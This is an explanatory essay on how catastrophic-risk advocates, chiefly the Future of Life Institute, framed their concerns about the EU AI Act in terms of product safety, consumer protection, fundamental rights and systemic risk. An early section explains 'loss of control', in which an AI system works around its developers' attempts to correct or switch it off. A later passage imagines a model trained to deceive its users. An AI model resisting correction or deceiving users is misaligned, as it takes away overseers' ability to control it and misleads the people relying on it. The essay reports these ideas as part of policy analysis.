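# How catastrophic AI risk was put into the language of EU law: systemic risk, product safety, consumer protection and fundamental rights

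## What advocates feared and what EU law could say

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses, sets conditions for others, and places duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and companies, charities and research groups lobbied on it for the next three years.

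A few of those groups took part because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. In their proposals to lawmakers, however, they wrote mostly about product safety, consumer protection and fundamental rights, and later about systemic risk, a term with a long history in finance. Their choice of these terms, none of which means extinction, depended partly on what exactly they feared and partly on what kinds of law the EU can make.

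### The feared outcomes

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. The difference matters in politics because a legislator who finds extinction far-fetched may still want a law against mass-casualty accidents, and such a law would also address some possible causes of extinction.

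AI could contribute to either outcome in two ways. One is misuse, where someone uses an AI system to help them do harm, for instance to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The other is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers might train a system towards a goal slightly different from the one they wanted and give it the means to act on its own for long periods. The system might then work around their attempts to correct it, because it could not reach its goal if it were switched off. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is.

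Misuse is more familiar to lawyers than loss of control because it involves an offender and an identifiable use of a tool. Loss of control may involve neither, and it could begin on a developer's own computers before the company has sold anything.

### The power to regulate a market

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties, and the treaties give it no specific power over AI. Marusvić points out in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that governments last amended the treaties in 2009, and that EU lawmakers have therefore approached AI through the single market, in which goods and services move freely between member states. They used Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets Parliament and Council align national laws for the sake of "the establishment and functioning of the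 internal market" (*Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2020).

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal applies this power to AI by arguing that a single EU law would keep differing national rules from splitting the market and leaving companies unsure of their obligations. Some member states were already considering AI rules of their own. The argument does not depend on how bad the harms from AI might become. The Commission also relied on Article 16, a separate treaty power over data protection, but only for certain rules on personal data, notably those on police use of remote biometric identification.

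Courts can enforce the limits of Article 114. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive against tobacco advertising, and Marusvić draws two rules from the judgment. EU lawmakers may act against trade barriers that do not exist yet, if those barriers are likely and the law is designed to prevent them. They may not use Article 114 when their real purpose is something else, such as public health, and the market is incidental. She thinks opponents could raise a similar objection to the AI Act over its protection of fundamental rights.

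Safety laws regularly pass this test. Under Article 114(3), the Commission must aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers. Two of the advocates' favourite terms are therefore close to the treaty's own wording.

A dispute about policing showed how much a law's stated purpose matters. In 2022 officials from the member states asked whether the proposal's rules on police use of AI belonged under the treaty article on police cooperation instead. The Council Legal Service's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) concluded that they did not. It described the proposal as a "product safety framework" and observed that none of its stated aims referred to public security. The opinion did not discuss catastrophes, but its defence of the legal basis relied on the proposal's market aims and the absence of security aims. An amendment that made protection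 from mass-casualty AI the law's main declared purpose might well have weakened that defence.

The same opinion contains the best evidence that the treaty left more room than this. It cites a 2019 judgment on the EU's firearms directive, which EU lawmakers had tightened to improve public security against terrorism and other crime. The Czech Republic challenged the changes, but the Court still upheld the use of Article 114, because differing national rules on the safety of goods obstruct trade, and because guns endanger the general public as well as their users. The same reasoning would seem to apply to an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up a body to watch for financial collapse, also rests on Article 114. The treaty meant that an EU law on AI had to be framed in terms of products, sales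 and diverging national rules, but it does not seem to have prevented such a law from naming mass deaths among the harms to prevent.

Other boundaries are firmer. National security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A system marketed for both civilian and military purposes is still covered. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Advocates who worry about loss of control have reason to dislike that exclusion, since on its face it covers the period when a developer first runs a new and poorly understood model.

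The European Parliament and Council again cited Article 114 when they amended the Act in July 2026 with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### How the 2021 proposal sorted AI

Within these limits, the Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and justified this largely by the lower cost of compliance.

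The binding rules were modelled on product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it. In the AI Act, the manufacturer's role falls to the provider, the company that develops a system and places it on the market. The European Commission's proposal divided uses of AI into three groups. It banned unacceptable uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens. It allowed high-risk uses if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and passed a conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. All other uses carried light transparency duties or none. In its impact assessment, the Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal negotiators reached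 in December 2023.

A system's intended purpose decided which group it fell into. The adopted Act defines this as the use the provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Software that recognises shapes in images would face no special duties if its maker sold it for sorting holiday photographs, but it would have to pass the conformity assessment if sold as a safety component of a surgical robot.

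This worked tolerably for AI that does one job. But the advocates worried most about general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Such a model has no single intended purpose, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that a system without a specific purpose is hard to place in any of the scheme's risk categories. The 2021 text said only that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate, as appropriate, with the companies that built on them.

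The proposal's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, was also limited to systems "whose risks have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". The Commission could add new uses later, but only within areas that the law had already named. A danger from models that did not yet exist was therefore unlikely to be covered. Loss of control was even harder to cover, because the proposal classified systems by the use their provider intended, and no provider would list loss of control as an intended use. The nearest provision was a requirement for human oversight, which applied only to systems that were high-risk for some other reason, such as their use in hiring or policing.

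The adopted Act covers misuse a little better. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose and results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The clause on interaction with other systems could conceivably cover some accidents that no person intends.

### Four legal vocabularies

Product safety law covers goods such as machines, toys and medical devices. It deals with whether a product might injure someone and what the maker did to prevent it. If a toy company puts a talking AI system into a doll, it has to show before the doll goes on sale that the system will not, for example, encourage a child to climb out of a window. This approach appeals to people worried about catastrophe because the maker must show that a product is safe before selling it.

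Consumer protection law deals with the unequal relationship between a business and its customers. Its core idea is that people should be properly informed and free to choose. A typical case would be an online shop that used AI to detect when a customer was tired and then showed a false countdown to hurry the purchase. In 2021 the European Commission expected existing consumer, data protection and digital services law to deal with much of the manipulation of adults. It reserved the AI Act's ban on manipulation for techniques that are likely to cause physical or psychological harm and that either work below a person's awareness or exploit vulnerable groups.

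Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and free expression. The standard example of AI violating them is software that ranks female job applicants below equally qualified men. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives unfair hiring decisions and refusals of public benefits as reasons for the law. Article 2 of the Charter also protects the right to life, which human extinction would violate. However, the Commission's 2021 list of the Charter rights that its proposal would protect includes dignity, privacy, fair trials and the environment, but not the right to life.

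The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down the banks that lent it money and leave healthy firms unable to borrow to pay wages. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the idea through the bank runs of the 1930s and the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s. A much-cited definition from that literature distinguishes the breakdown of an entire system from the breakdown of its individual parts. The 2008 crisis gave the term its place in EU law. Supervisors had watched banks one at a time and paid too little attention to the links between them, so in 2010 the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor the whole system and issue warnings. The Board's founding regulation, in the current version summarised by the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, defines systemic risk as "a risk of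 disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy of the EU or of a member state, and the functioning of the internal market.

The term had already loosened before it reached AI. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, obliges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, but it does not define the phrase. It lists four categories:

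- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

These harms count as systemic mostly because of the size of the platform and the speed at which content spreads on it. None of them requires a chain of failing institutions. Hacker and colleagues note that the DSA, like the AI Act, rests on Article 114, yet it does not require a systemic risk to affect the market. The AI Act's definition, which lawmakers limited to risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, does require that. This difference is more evidence that the treaty determined less of the wording than one might assume.

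Of the four vocabularies, systemic risk accommodates catastrophe most easily. Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and found four recurring features: large scale, harm to a collective beyond the sum of individual injuries, possible irreversibility, and complex interactions that make the outcome hard to predict. Extinction is the most extreme case of scale and irreversibility. But a term this broad also covers election interference and teenage addiction to social media, so anyone who used it for catastrophic risk would have to share it with people concerned about those harms.

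### The parties

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in the United States in 2014, works on large-scale dangers from AI and other powerful technologies. It lobbied on the AI Act from early on, and several smaller groups shared its concerns. Digital rights organisations, many of them members of the network European Digital Rights, focused on surveillance, discrimination and police use of AI, and criticised the product safety approach for neglecting the people AI systems affect. Industry included the large American developers, European start-ups and the many firms that build on other companies' models, and most of it wanted narrow definitions and light duties.

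Only the Commission drafts EU legislation, so Parliament and the Council started from its 2021 text. Both amended it and then had to agree on a common version. During 2023, Parliament pushed for more emphasis on fundamental rights, while several governments in the Council resisted its approach. Gstrein and colleagues call the outcome a hybrid, mostly about product safety, standards and consumer protection, with some provisions on rights.

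### Three explanations for the choice of words

The simplest explanation is that advocates wrote about products and consumers because those are subjects on which the EU can legislate. The tobacco judgment and the Council lawyers' opinion support this, but the firearms judgment and the DSA count against it. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, whatever the treaty allowed, lobbyists in 2021 or 2022 were amending an existing draft and had to fit their amendments to its articles and definitions. On this explanation, the design of the Commission's draft did more than the treaty to keep extinction out of the advocates' papers.

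Another possibility is that advocates chose milder words as a tactic, because they thought talk of extinction would damage their credibility with officials or put off possible allies. It would suggest this if an organisation had warned the public of extinction but left it out of its papers for Brussels in the same months. Even that evidence would need careful reading, because people properly write differently for a legislative committee than for a newspaper.

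The third explanation is that the papers stated what advocates actually believed, which was that present and future harms have a common remedy. Requiring developers to test their models, document weaknesses and answer for failures might reduce discrimination now and the risk of catastrophe later. Advocates who believed this had no need to disguise their concerns.

These explanations can all be true of the same organisation, and even of the same document. A demand that developers test their models before release fits all of them, so it is weak evidence of motive. Cases where present and future harms called for different rules are better evidence, because advocates had to decide which rules to press for.

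## Product safety and consumer protection in the Future of Life Institute's proposals

FLI hired its first two staff for EU work in 2021: Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher. In January 2022 they advertised for a third colleague on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts human extinction among its main concerns. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread on the forum, Brakel and Uuk named two priorities for FLI in Europe: to regulate lethal autonomous weapons and to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence".

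FLI also ran a website for anyone who needed to follow the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* page there introduces the organisation in much the same words as the thread. The priority on weapons is identical, but the other priority is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". A few lines earlier, the page describes FLI's work as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies", so the different wording would have done little to hide FLI's concern with such risks. But someone at FLI evidently thought the word "existential" suited the thread's readers better than the website's.

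### The papers for lawmakers

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) responded to the Commission's draft. According to online reading notes entitled *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, it had three headings: the full and future risks of AI, the protection of fundamental rights, and AI innovation in Europe. Under the third, FLI asked for better "sandboxes", schemes in which firms can try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

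FLI came closest to expressing its long-term worry when it warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", the language model OpenAI had released in 2020 (quoted in the notes *Brakel2021FLIPosition*). FLI concluded that developers should have to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not just the purposes they chose to state.

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published more detailed papers, *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* in March and *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* in May. Neither contains the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic", nor does a slightly reworded second version of the May paper. FLI wrote instead about "risks to fundamental rights, health, and safety". Its examples were language models that had spread extremist content, shown bias against Muslims or revealed personal data, and a chatbot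 built on GPT-3 that had told a person to commit suicide.

The closest example to a disaster in either paper is the Boeing 737 MAX, which FLI cited in March. Regulators had certified the aircraft, and it crashed twice before investigators found that flight-control software had been pushing its nose down. FLI called the software AI-based, which is a loose use of the term. It wanted national authorities to report AI incidents to an EU database, and compared this to the Seveso directive, the EU's law on major industrial accidents. Comparisons with aviation and chemical plants raise the risk of mass deaths without relying on speculative scenarios, and FLI could have made much more of them.

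The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already using this vocabulary before the Commission drafted the product safety law to which FLI later proposed changes. *Additional Comments on the "White Paper"* (2020) responded to an earlier consultation, before FLI had any staff in the EU, and is mostly about conformity assessment and liability. FLI was particularly concerned about products that go on learning after sale. It gave the example of a cleaning robot that learns the layout of one customer's office and gradually becomes different from every other robot of the same model, so that the original safety check no longer describes it. FLI wanted officials to set a date for each such product to be checked again.

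The Commission's White Paper had already treated AI as a matter of safety and liability, so this framing did not come from FLI alone. By the time of its 2020 comments, FLI had found a way to express a long-term concern in the same terms. A system that changes after its maker has tested it is a problem for product regulators, and it is also a standard element of loss of control. FLI admitted that such products were "not particularly common, today", but argued that ignoring them would be "negligent and short-sighted".

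### Four articles on general purpose AI

FLI wrote the core of its 2022 proposals as four draft articles, each with a short justification, which a member of Parliament could have tabled without changes. FLI also had an opportunity to influence the Council's text, because the French government was revising an article on general purpose AI that the Slovenian government had added during its Council presidency.

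The opening article defined a general purpose AI system as one that performs "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or answering questions, and that can have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". FLI explained the idea by comparing two image recognition systems, one that finds signs of skin cancer and one that finds potholes in roads, with a single system that can do both and so has two intended purposes. This definition would help safety because the law would cover a model by default, before anyone knew what people would use it for. FLI argued that this was needed because software can spread to new areas faster than the EU can pass laws about them.

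However, the definition is a very loose description of the systems FLI feared. A small program that examines both skin and potholes might qualify alongside the largest language models. FLI knew that size mattered, because the paper includes a graph of the computing power used to train leading systems, but it left computing power out of the definition and so asked for the same duties from everyone.

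Article 4a set out those duties. Providers of general purpose systems would have to:

- meet the draft's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- meet its other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- give users and others in the supply chain instructions and safety information;
- check regularly for new risks, including any they discovered while exploring new uses;
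- register their systems in an EU database.

The duty to keep checking addresses the worry about unforeseen capabilities. FLI pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to process ordinary language, and that the model had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs as well. An official could take this as a remark about quality control, while someone worried about catastrophe would take it to mean that a developer might release a model without knowing that it could help with a cyberattack. FLI went a little further in March, when it asked for the planned AI Board, a committee of regulators, to monitor general purpose systems. It expected even larger systems to be able to do "other unexpected and potentially risky tasks".

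In its justification for Article 4a, FLI also noted that companies may build several hundred applications on one language model, so a single fault in the model can turn up in all of them. Its example was the bias against Muslims, which could pass into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. The same reasoning would cover a model accidentally trained to deceive its users in certain situations, since the products built on it could inherit that behaviour. FLI did not make this argument itself and may not have had it in mind.

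The duty to meet the other high-risk requirements would have extended human oversight to every general purpose system, which is about as close as the proposal comes to addressing loss of control. The phrase "to the fullest extent possible" weakens this duty, since a provider could argue that little was possible.

Article 4b required a conformity assessment before a system went on the market. A notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to check products, would examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation. The developer could then attach the CE marking, the mark found on toys and kettles sold in the EU. FLI argued that this would help small companies, because one check on the underlying system would spare hundreds of its customers from doing their own. It took this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, which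 had warned that if the law left out general purpose systems, the whole burden would fall on the firms that used them, some of which might find compliance impossible.

The proposals appealed to people worried about catastrophe because an outsider could block a system before release. But the check was for accuracy, robustness and resistance to hacking, which are easier to assess in a system with a specific job, such as detecting potholes, than in one without. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares this mismatch in its subtitle to fitting "a square peg into a round hole". A model might also pass on all three counts and still be capable of helping someone make a pathogen. That risk would have been left to the duty on foreseeable misuse, and FLI conceded that developers could not foresee every use. FLI also did not ask for checks on models still in training,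 or on those a company ran only in its own laboratory.

The remaining article, 4c, divided responsibility along the supply chain. A company that adapted a general purpose system could become a provider alongside the original developer. FLI wanted the developers to remain responsible because they were best placed to assess their own systems. It added that they were almost all large American or Chinese companies, a point likely to appeal to EU lawmakers. The safety argument is good, because a start-up that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model cannot retrain the model if it behaves dangerously. But FLI's drafting was less clear than its explanation. The article made the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", and Article 28 dealt with cases such as a customer substantially modifying the system. Read strictly, this might have released the developer from responsibility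 whenever a customer made such a modification.

All four articles fit any of the explanations for FLI's choice of words, but the strictness of Article 4b provides a little more evidence. As FLI complained in March, the Commission would let companies assess many high-risk systems themselves, without outside review. FLI proposed giving people harmed by those systems a right to complain to a regulator afterwards, but it wanted an outside check on general purpose systems beforehand. A group concerned only with discrimination in hiring or policing would probably have reversed those remedies. The saving for small companies is also a reason for FLI's arrangement, so this doesn't prove a hidden priority, but one would expect a group that feared future models to be strictest about general purpose systems.

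The March paper also proposed a one-word amendment to the Commission's power to add high-risk uses. Under the draft, the Commission could add a use only if it both fell within an area already listed and was at least as dangerous as the existing high-risk uses. FLI proposed replacing "both" with "one" in the draft, so that meeting either condition would be enough. This would have let the Commission respond to a danger in an area that nobody had thought of in 2021. FLI gave finance, healthcare and the environment as examples, and it made the case together with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Lawmakers kept the requirement to meet both conditions.

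### Manipulation and harm to society

The Commission's proposed ban on manipulation required physical or psychological harm to a person. FLI's work on manipulation began with this requirement, which it thought missed cases where each person suffers little but the public suffers a lot. In its 2021 position paper, FLI wrote that AI might cause "societal-level harms, even when they cause only negligible harms to individuals". The argument also appeared in an opinion article for the news site EURACTIV, and Brakel and Uuk recommended the article to a questioner in their thread.

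The amendment in FLI's March 2022 paper removed the reference to subliminal techniques and added harm to "society at large". One of its two main examples was Facebook's automated recommendations, which, according to the company's internal research, accounted for 64 per cent of the times users joined extremist groups, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. The other was Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum, a poor choice because Britain's data protection regulator had concluded in 2020 that the company took no part in the campaign beyond some early enquiries. FLI made a sounder point about the law, which was that the Digital Services Act's duties on harms to society bind only the largest platforms, although a small company's system could do damage too.

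FLI drew support from *Beyond the individual* (2021), a paper by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha on AI's harm to society. Smuha argues that EU law relies heavily on individuals to challenge harmful practices. When a harm is spread thinly over millions of people, no one may have enough reason, or the legal standing, to go to court. Catastrophic risk raises a similar problem. A small chance of a terrible accident harms no identifiable person until the accident happens, so it is hard to address through laws built around individual victims.

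Other researchers with the same worries used the same term. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) asked the Commission to have broader harms to society assessed. They submitted it through Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so officials could see from the centre's name what the researchers studied.

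FLI's amendment would have banned any AI system that significantly distorts a person's behaviour "or causes or is likely to cause" significant harm to a person or to society at large. Because of the first "or", the harm need not come from manipulation. Taken literally, the clause would prohibit every AI system likely to do society significant harm, including a model likely to cause a catastrophe. It would also have given courts the impossible job of deciding which technologies are bad for society. The wording was probably a drafting mistake rather than a deliberate attempt to ban dangerous AI, because the explanation underneath discusses only manipulation, and FLI's parallel clause on vulnerable groups does link the harm to the distorted behaviour.

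FLI got part of what it asked for. The adopted Act covers deceptive and purposefully manipulative techniques as well as subliminal ones. It considers a system's effect, not just its objective, which had been one of FLI's main concerns. It also requires the harm to be "significant", a word FLI had supported. However, the harm must still fall on a person or a group of persons, and the Act omits "society at large".

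In a less noticed proposal on conflicts of interest, FLI wanted providers to tell people when an AI system might be serving someone else, for example by recommending a product because the seller had an arrangement with the developer. It had raised this in 2020 under the name of AI "loyalty", and in 2021 it suggested that AI doing the work of doctors, lawyers or financial advisers should meet the professional standards of those jobs. These are ordinary consumer protection measures, but they address something similar to the problem of control, since in both cases a system pursues an aim that its user cannot see. FLI did not draw this comparison in its papers. Somebody at the company knows about a hidden commission and can disclose it, but a disclosure rule would not help against an aim that the developer had never noticed.

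### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law determines who pays when a product injures someone. In its 2020 comments, FLI argued that this matters because victims receive compensation and because companies that expect to pay take more care. The second reason was more important for future systems, and FLI challenged two defences that might let developers avoid liability.

The development risk defence lets a producer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. FLI argued that this defence should not protect developers of systems that continue to learn. Although developers may not know what will go wrong, the unpredictability of such systems is itself "entirely predictable with current knowledge". A second defence covers defects that arose after the product reached the customer. FLI argued that it should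 not apply where the product's own learning caused the harm, because the ability to learn was what the company was selling. It accepted exceptions where, for instance, customers cut a system off from safety updates or deliberately trained it to misbehave.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove in court that a company's fault had caused them harm through AI, partly by letting judges order the disclosure of evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) led its *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) with the directive and published a position on it a year later. By March 2024 the proposal was stalling. In its *European Commission Manifesto*, FLI urged the next Commission to return to the directive and asked for compensation for "both immaterial and societal damages". It also warned that the most capable general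 purpose models were changing so fast that courts might struggle to say how much care a developer should have taken. That is an argument for holding developers liable whether or not they were careless, which went further than the Commission's proposal.

The Commission abandoned the directive in 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, called the directive an "early casualty" of a drive for deregulation.

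FLI got more of what it wanted in the new Product Liability Directive, which Parliament and the Council adopted in October 2024 and which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, which settles a question FLI had raised in 2020. Makers can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after sale if it came from software under their control. The development risk defence remains, although member states may restrict it. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for harm to society.

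Liability is a weak instrument against the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a trillion-euro claim deters it no more than bankruptcy does, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction. For someone with FLI's concerns, liability is useful because developers who must pay for smaller accidents have a reason to find and fix faults that might do far more harm in a more capable system. This relies on small accidents having the same causes as large ones, which may be true of poor testing but is much less certain for loss of control.

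### Staff, money and access

FLI's entire EU team in January 2022 was Brakel and Uuk. Effective altruists estimated at the time that about five people from their movement worked full-time on EU AI policy. Brakel and Uuk had time for only some governments, including those of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France.

FLI's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), puts its donations for 2025 at about 38.5 million euros, nearly all of it an unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation. FLI reported no spending on lobbying in Germany that year. These figures are for the whole organisation, which also makes grants and campaigns on weapons, and they date from after the AI Act's adoption, so they can't be used to work out what the campaign of 2021 to 2023 cost. An earlier entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's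 *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), gives FLI's aim for the AI Act as the regulation of general-purpose AI models.

FLI made early progress on that aim. In May 2022 the French government circulated a text that would require builders of general purpose AI to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to run a risk management system. These requirements overlap heavily with FLI's Article 4a. FLI welcomed the text in its *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) and noted that it had advocated for the change since the first draft. Just before the text came out, FLI had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. That autumn Brakel shared a panel with the head of the Commission's AI unit and Brando Benifei, one of the members leading Parliament's work on the Act.

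It is hard to say how much of this was FLI's doing. In its March paper, FLI credited several of its ideas to members of Parliament. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had suggested covering general purpose systems in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee, and the industry committee had proposed something like FLI's plan for the AI Board to monitor them. FLI may have given them these ideas, or it may have cited them simply because it helps to show that a politician already agrees. ALLAI was also pressing for the inclusion of general purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) says that during 2024 FLI became one of the "most significant and established players" in AI policy in Europe and elsewhere, but organizations tend to describe their own influence favourably in annual reports.

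### Reasons given among effective altruists

When other effective altruists asked why FLI bothered with an EU law, Brakel and Uuk answered that it was the first law on AI by a major regulator. It could set other regulators on a path that would affect how the world later dealt with more powerful systems. They also mentioned the Brussels Effect, the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because global companies find it simpler to follow one standard or because other governments copy the law. On this reasoning, a 2022 amendment was worth fighting over even if its immediate subject was biased chatbots, because it might become the template for American or Asian rules in 2035.

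Effective altruists also argued that working on AI law early would build political capital. People who did so would gain contacts, expertise and a reputation for being useful, which they could draw on when more dangerous systems arrived. Those who stayed away would leave the influence to others. This gives an organisation a motive to write competent, moderate papers about whatever the legislator is discussing, since the papers build its standing even if lawmakers adopt nothing from them.

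Two of the arguments against getting involved are directly relevant to wording. Some people feared that explaining to officials how powerful AI might become would make governments race to build it first. Others worried that AI safety would become a partisan subject, with companies paying for convenient research or concealing risks, as had happened with tobacco and climate change. Both dangers come mostly from discussing very advanced AI openly and as a topic of its own, so an amendment about conformity assessment avoids them almost entirely.

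Brakel and Uuk never gave the fear of a race or of politicisation as a reason for FLI's choice of words, although they knew the debate and referred to arguments from it in their replies. They also did not act as if they feared the subject becoming public. They used the word "existential" on an open website under their own names, and mentioned a 20-million-euro grant programme to reduce existential risk. FLI's public project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, adds that FLI developed its position in close consultation with researchers including the Center for Human Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Any official who looked FLI up could have found this information quickly.

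The two men's comments in the thread point to a more ordinary explanation. They thought many policymakers and academics in the EU gave little thought to AI's longer-term effects or considered it premature to focus on them. They also regretted the shortage of practical policy research that took the long term seriously. An advocate who wants an amendment passed will lead with reasons that such readers already accept.

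Brakel and Uuk also argued that the two sets of concerns differed little in practice. They wrote that people who cared about bias and discrimination had good reason to worry about general purpose systems too, because a fault in such a system would reach many more people. The May 2022 paper made the same argument, but this time the audience was already convinced of the risk of extinction. They had even backed a joint statement by digital rights groups a few weeks earlier. This is the best evidence that FLI's talk of rights and safety in its papers was sincere, as far as it went. In July 2023, after warnings about AI from well-known scientists had become front-page news, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened its advice to the negotiators with "the safety threat from advanced AI systems".

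## Fundamental rights: joint campaigns with digital rights groups

Brakel and Uuk believed that people worried about bias and people worried about extinction had reason to want many of the same rules. Between 2021 and 2023 FLI put this into practice by campaigning with organisations that work on surveillance, discrimination and civil liberties. By April 2023 even groups that considered warnings of extinction baseless were asking lawmakers to impose duties on developers of general purpose AI.

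### The statement of November 2021

On 30 November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and 119 other organisations published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. EDRi drafted it with nine other groups, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum. FLI signed the text but did not help draft it. Other signatories included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and associations of refugees, app drivers and sex workers.

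The signatories set out nine goals. They wanted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing and the use of AI to profile migrants in ways that restrict the right to seek asylum. They wanted anyone using a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. People affected by the system's decisions would be entitled to an explanation and a legal remedy. Other goals concerned access for disabled people and AI's energy use. The harms they named were mostly discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy, which they said fell hardest on people already marginalised. They made no demand about general purpose AI.

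FLI shared some of these goals for its own reasons. The signatories wanted the Commission to be able to add new areas to the list of high-risk uses, so that the law could respond to "emerging risks for fundamental rights". FLI proposed a similar power in its March 2022 paper. Both also objected to the harm condition in the draft's ban on manipulation. FLI wanted to widen it, while the signatories wanted to drop it because they regarded manipulation as a violation of a person's autonomy even if it caused no further harm.

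Other parts of the statement fit poorly with FLI's approach. The signatories objected that the draft imposed most duties on developers, when much of the risk comes from how customers use a system. They also objected to the draft's reliance on product safety law, because it left political decisions to industry-dominated standards bodies. FLI, however, was basing its own proposals on product safety law and developers' duties. A footnote made the statement easier to sign despite these differences by describing the text as a "baseline agreement" and acknowledging that some signatories had more specific positions.

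Signing a statement takes little effort, and FLI did not have to say which of the nine goals mattered most to it, so its signature is poor evidence that it cared about asylum as much as about powerful models. Brakel and Uuk were more informative two months later, when they replied in their forum thread that FLI had tried to engage everyone in Brussels since May 2021. They added that many people there were unaware of long-term risks from AI but were generally "receptive". This suggests that FLI had been open with at least some of its allies about those risks, which were its main concern.

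### A joint article and a letter to Parliament

The campaign turned to general purpose AI in 2022. At the end of May, the news site EURACTIV published *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* by Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and FLI's Risto Uuk. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) argued that excluding general purpose systems had put "fundamental rights and safety" at risk. Their example was a language model that Meta had recently released to researchers. Meta admitted the model was prone to toxic language and harmful stereotypes, yet the draft law left all responsibility for the safety of such systems to the companies and people who used them.

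Shrishak and Uuk wanted the law to treat developers of general purpose systems as providers, and companies that apply the systems to specific tasks as users. In a passage quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI* (2022), they criticised the report of Parliament's two leading committees for failing to make this clear. FLI made the same demand in its paper of that month, but here it also came from someone at a civil liberties organisation.

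On 25 October 2022 ten organisations made a fuller version of the demand in a letter to members of Parliament, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). The signatories were:

- EDRi, Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, Homo Digitalis and Panoptykon, which work on digital rights;
- the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law;
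- FLI and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance.

All of them except The Future Society had signed the 2021 statement, which did not mention general purpose AI. Eleven months later, the same rights groups wrote to Parliament solely about general purpose AI.

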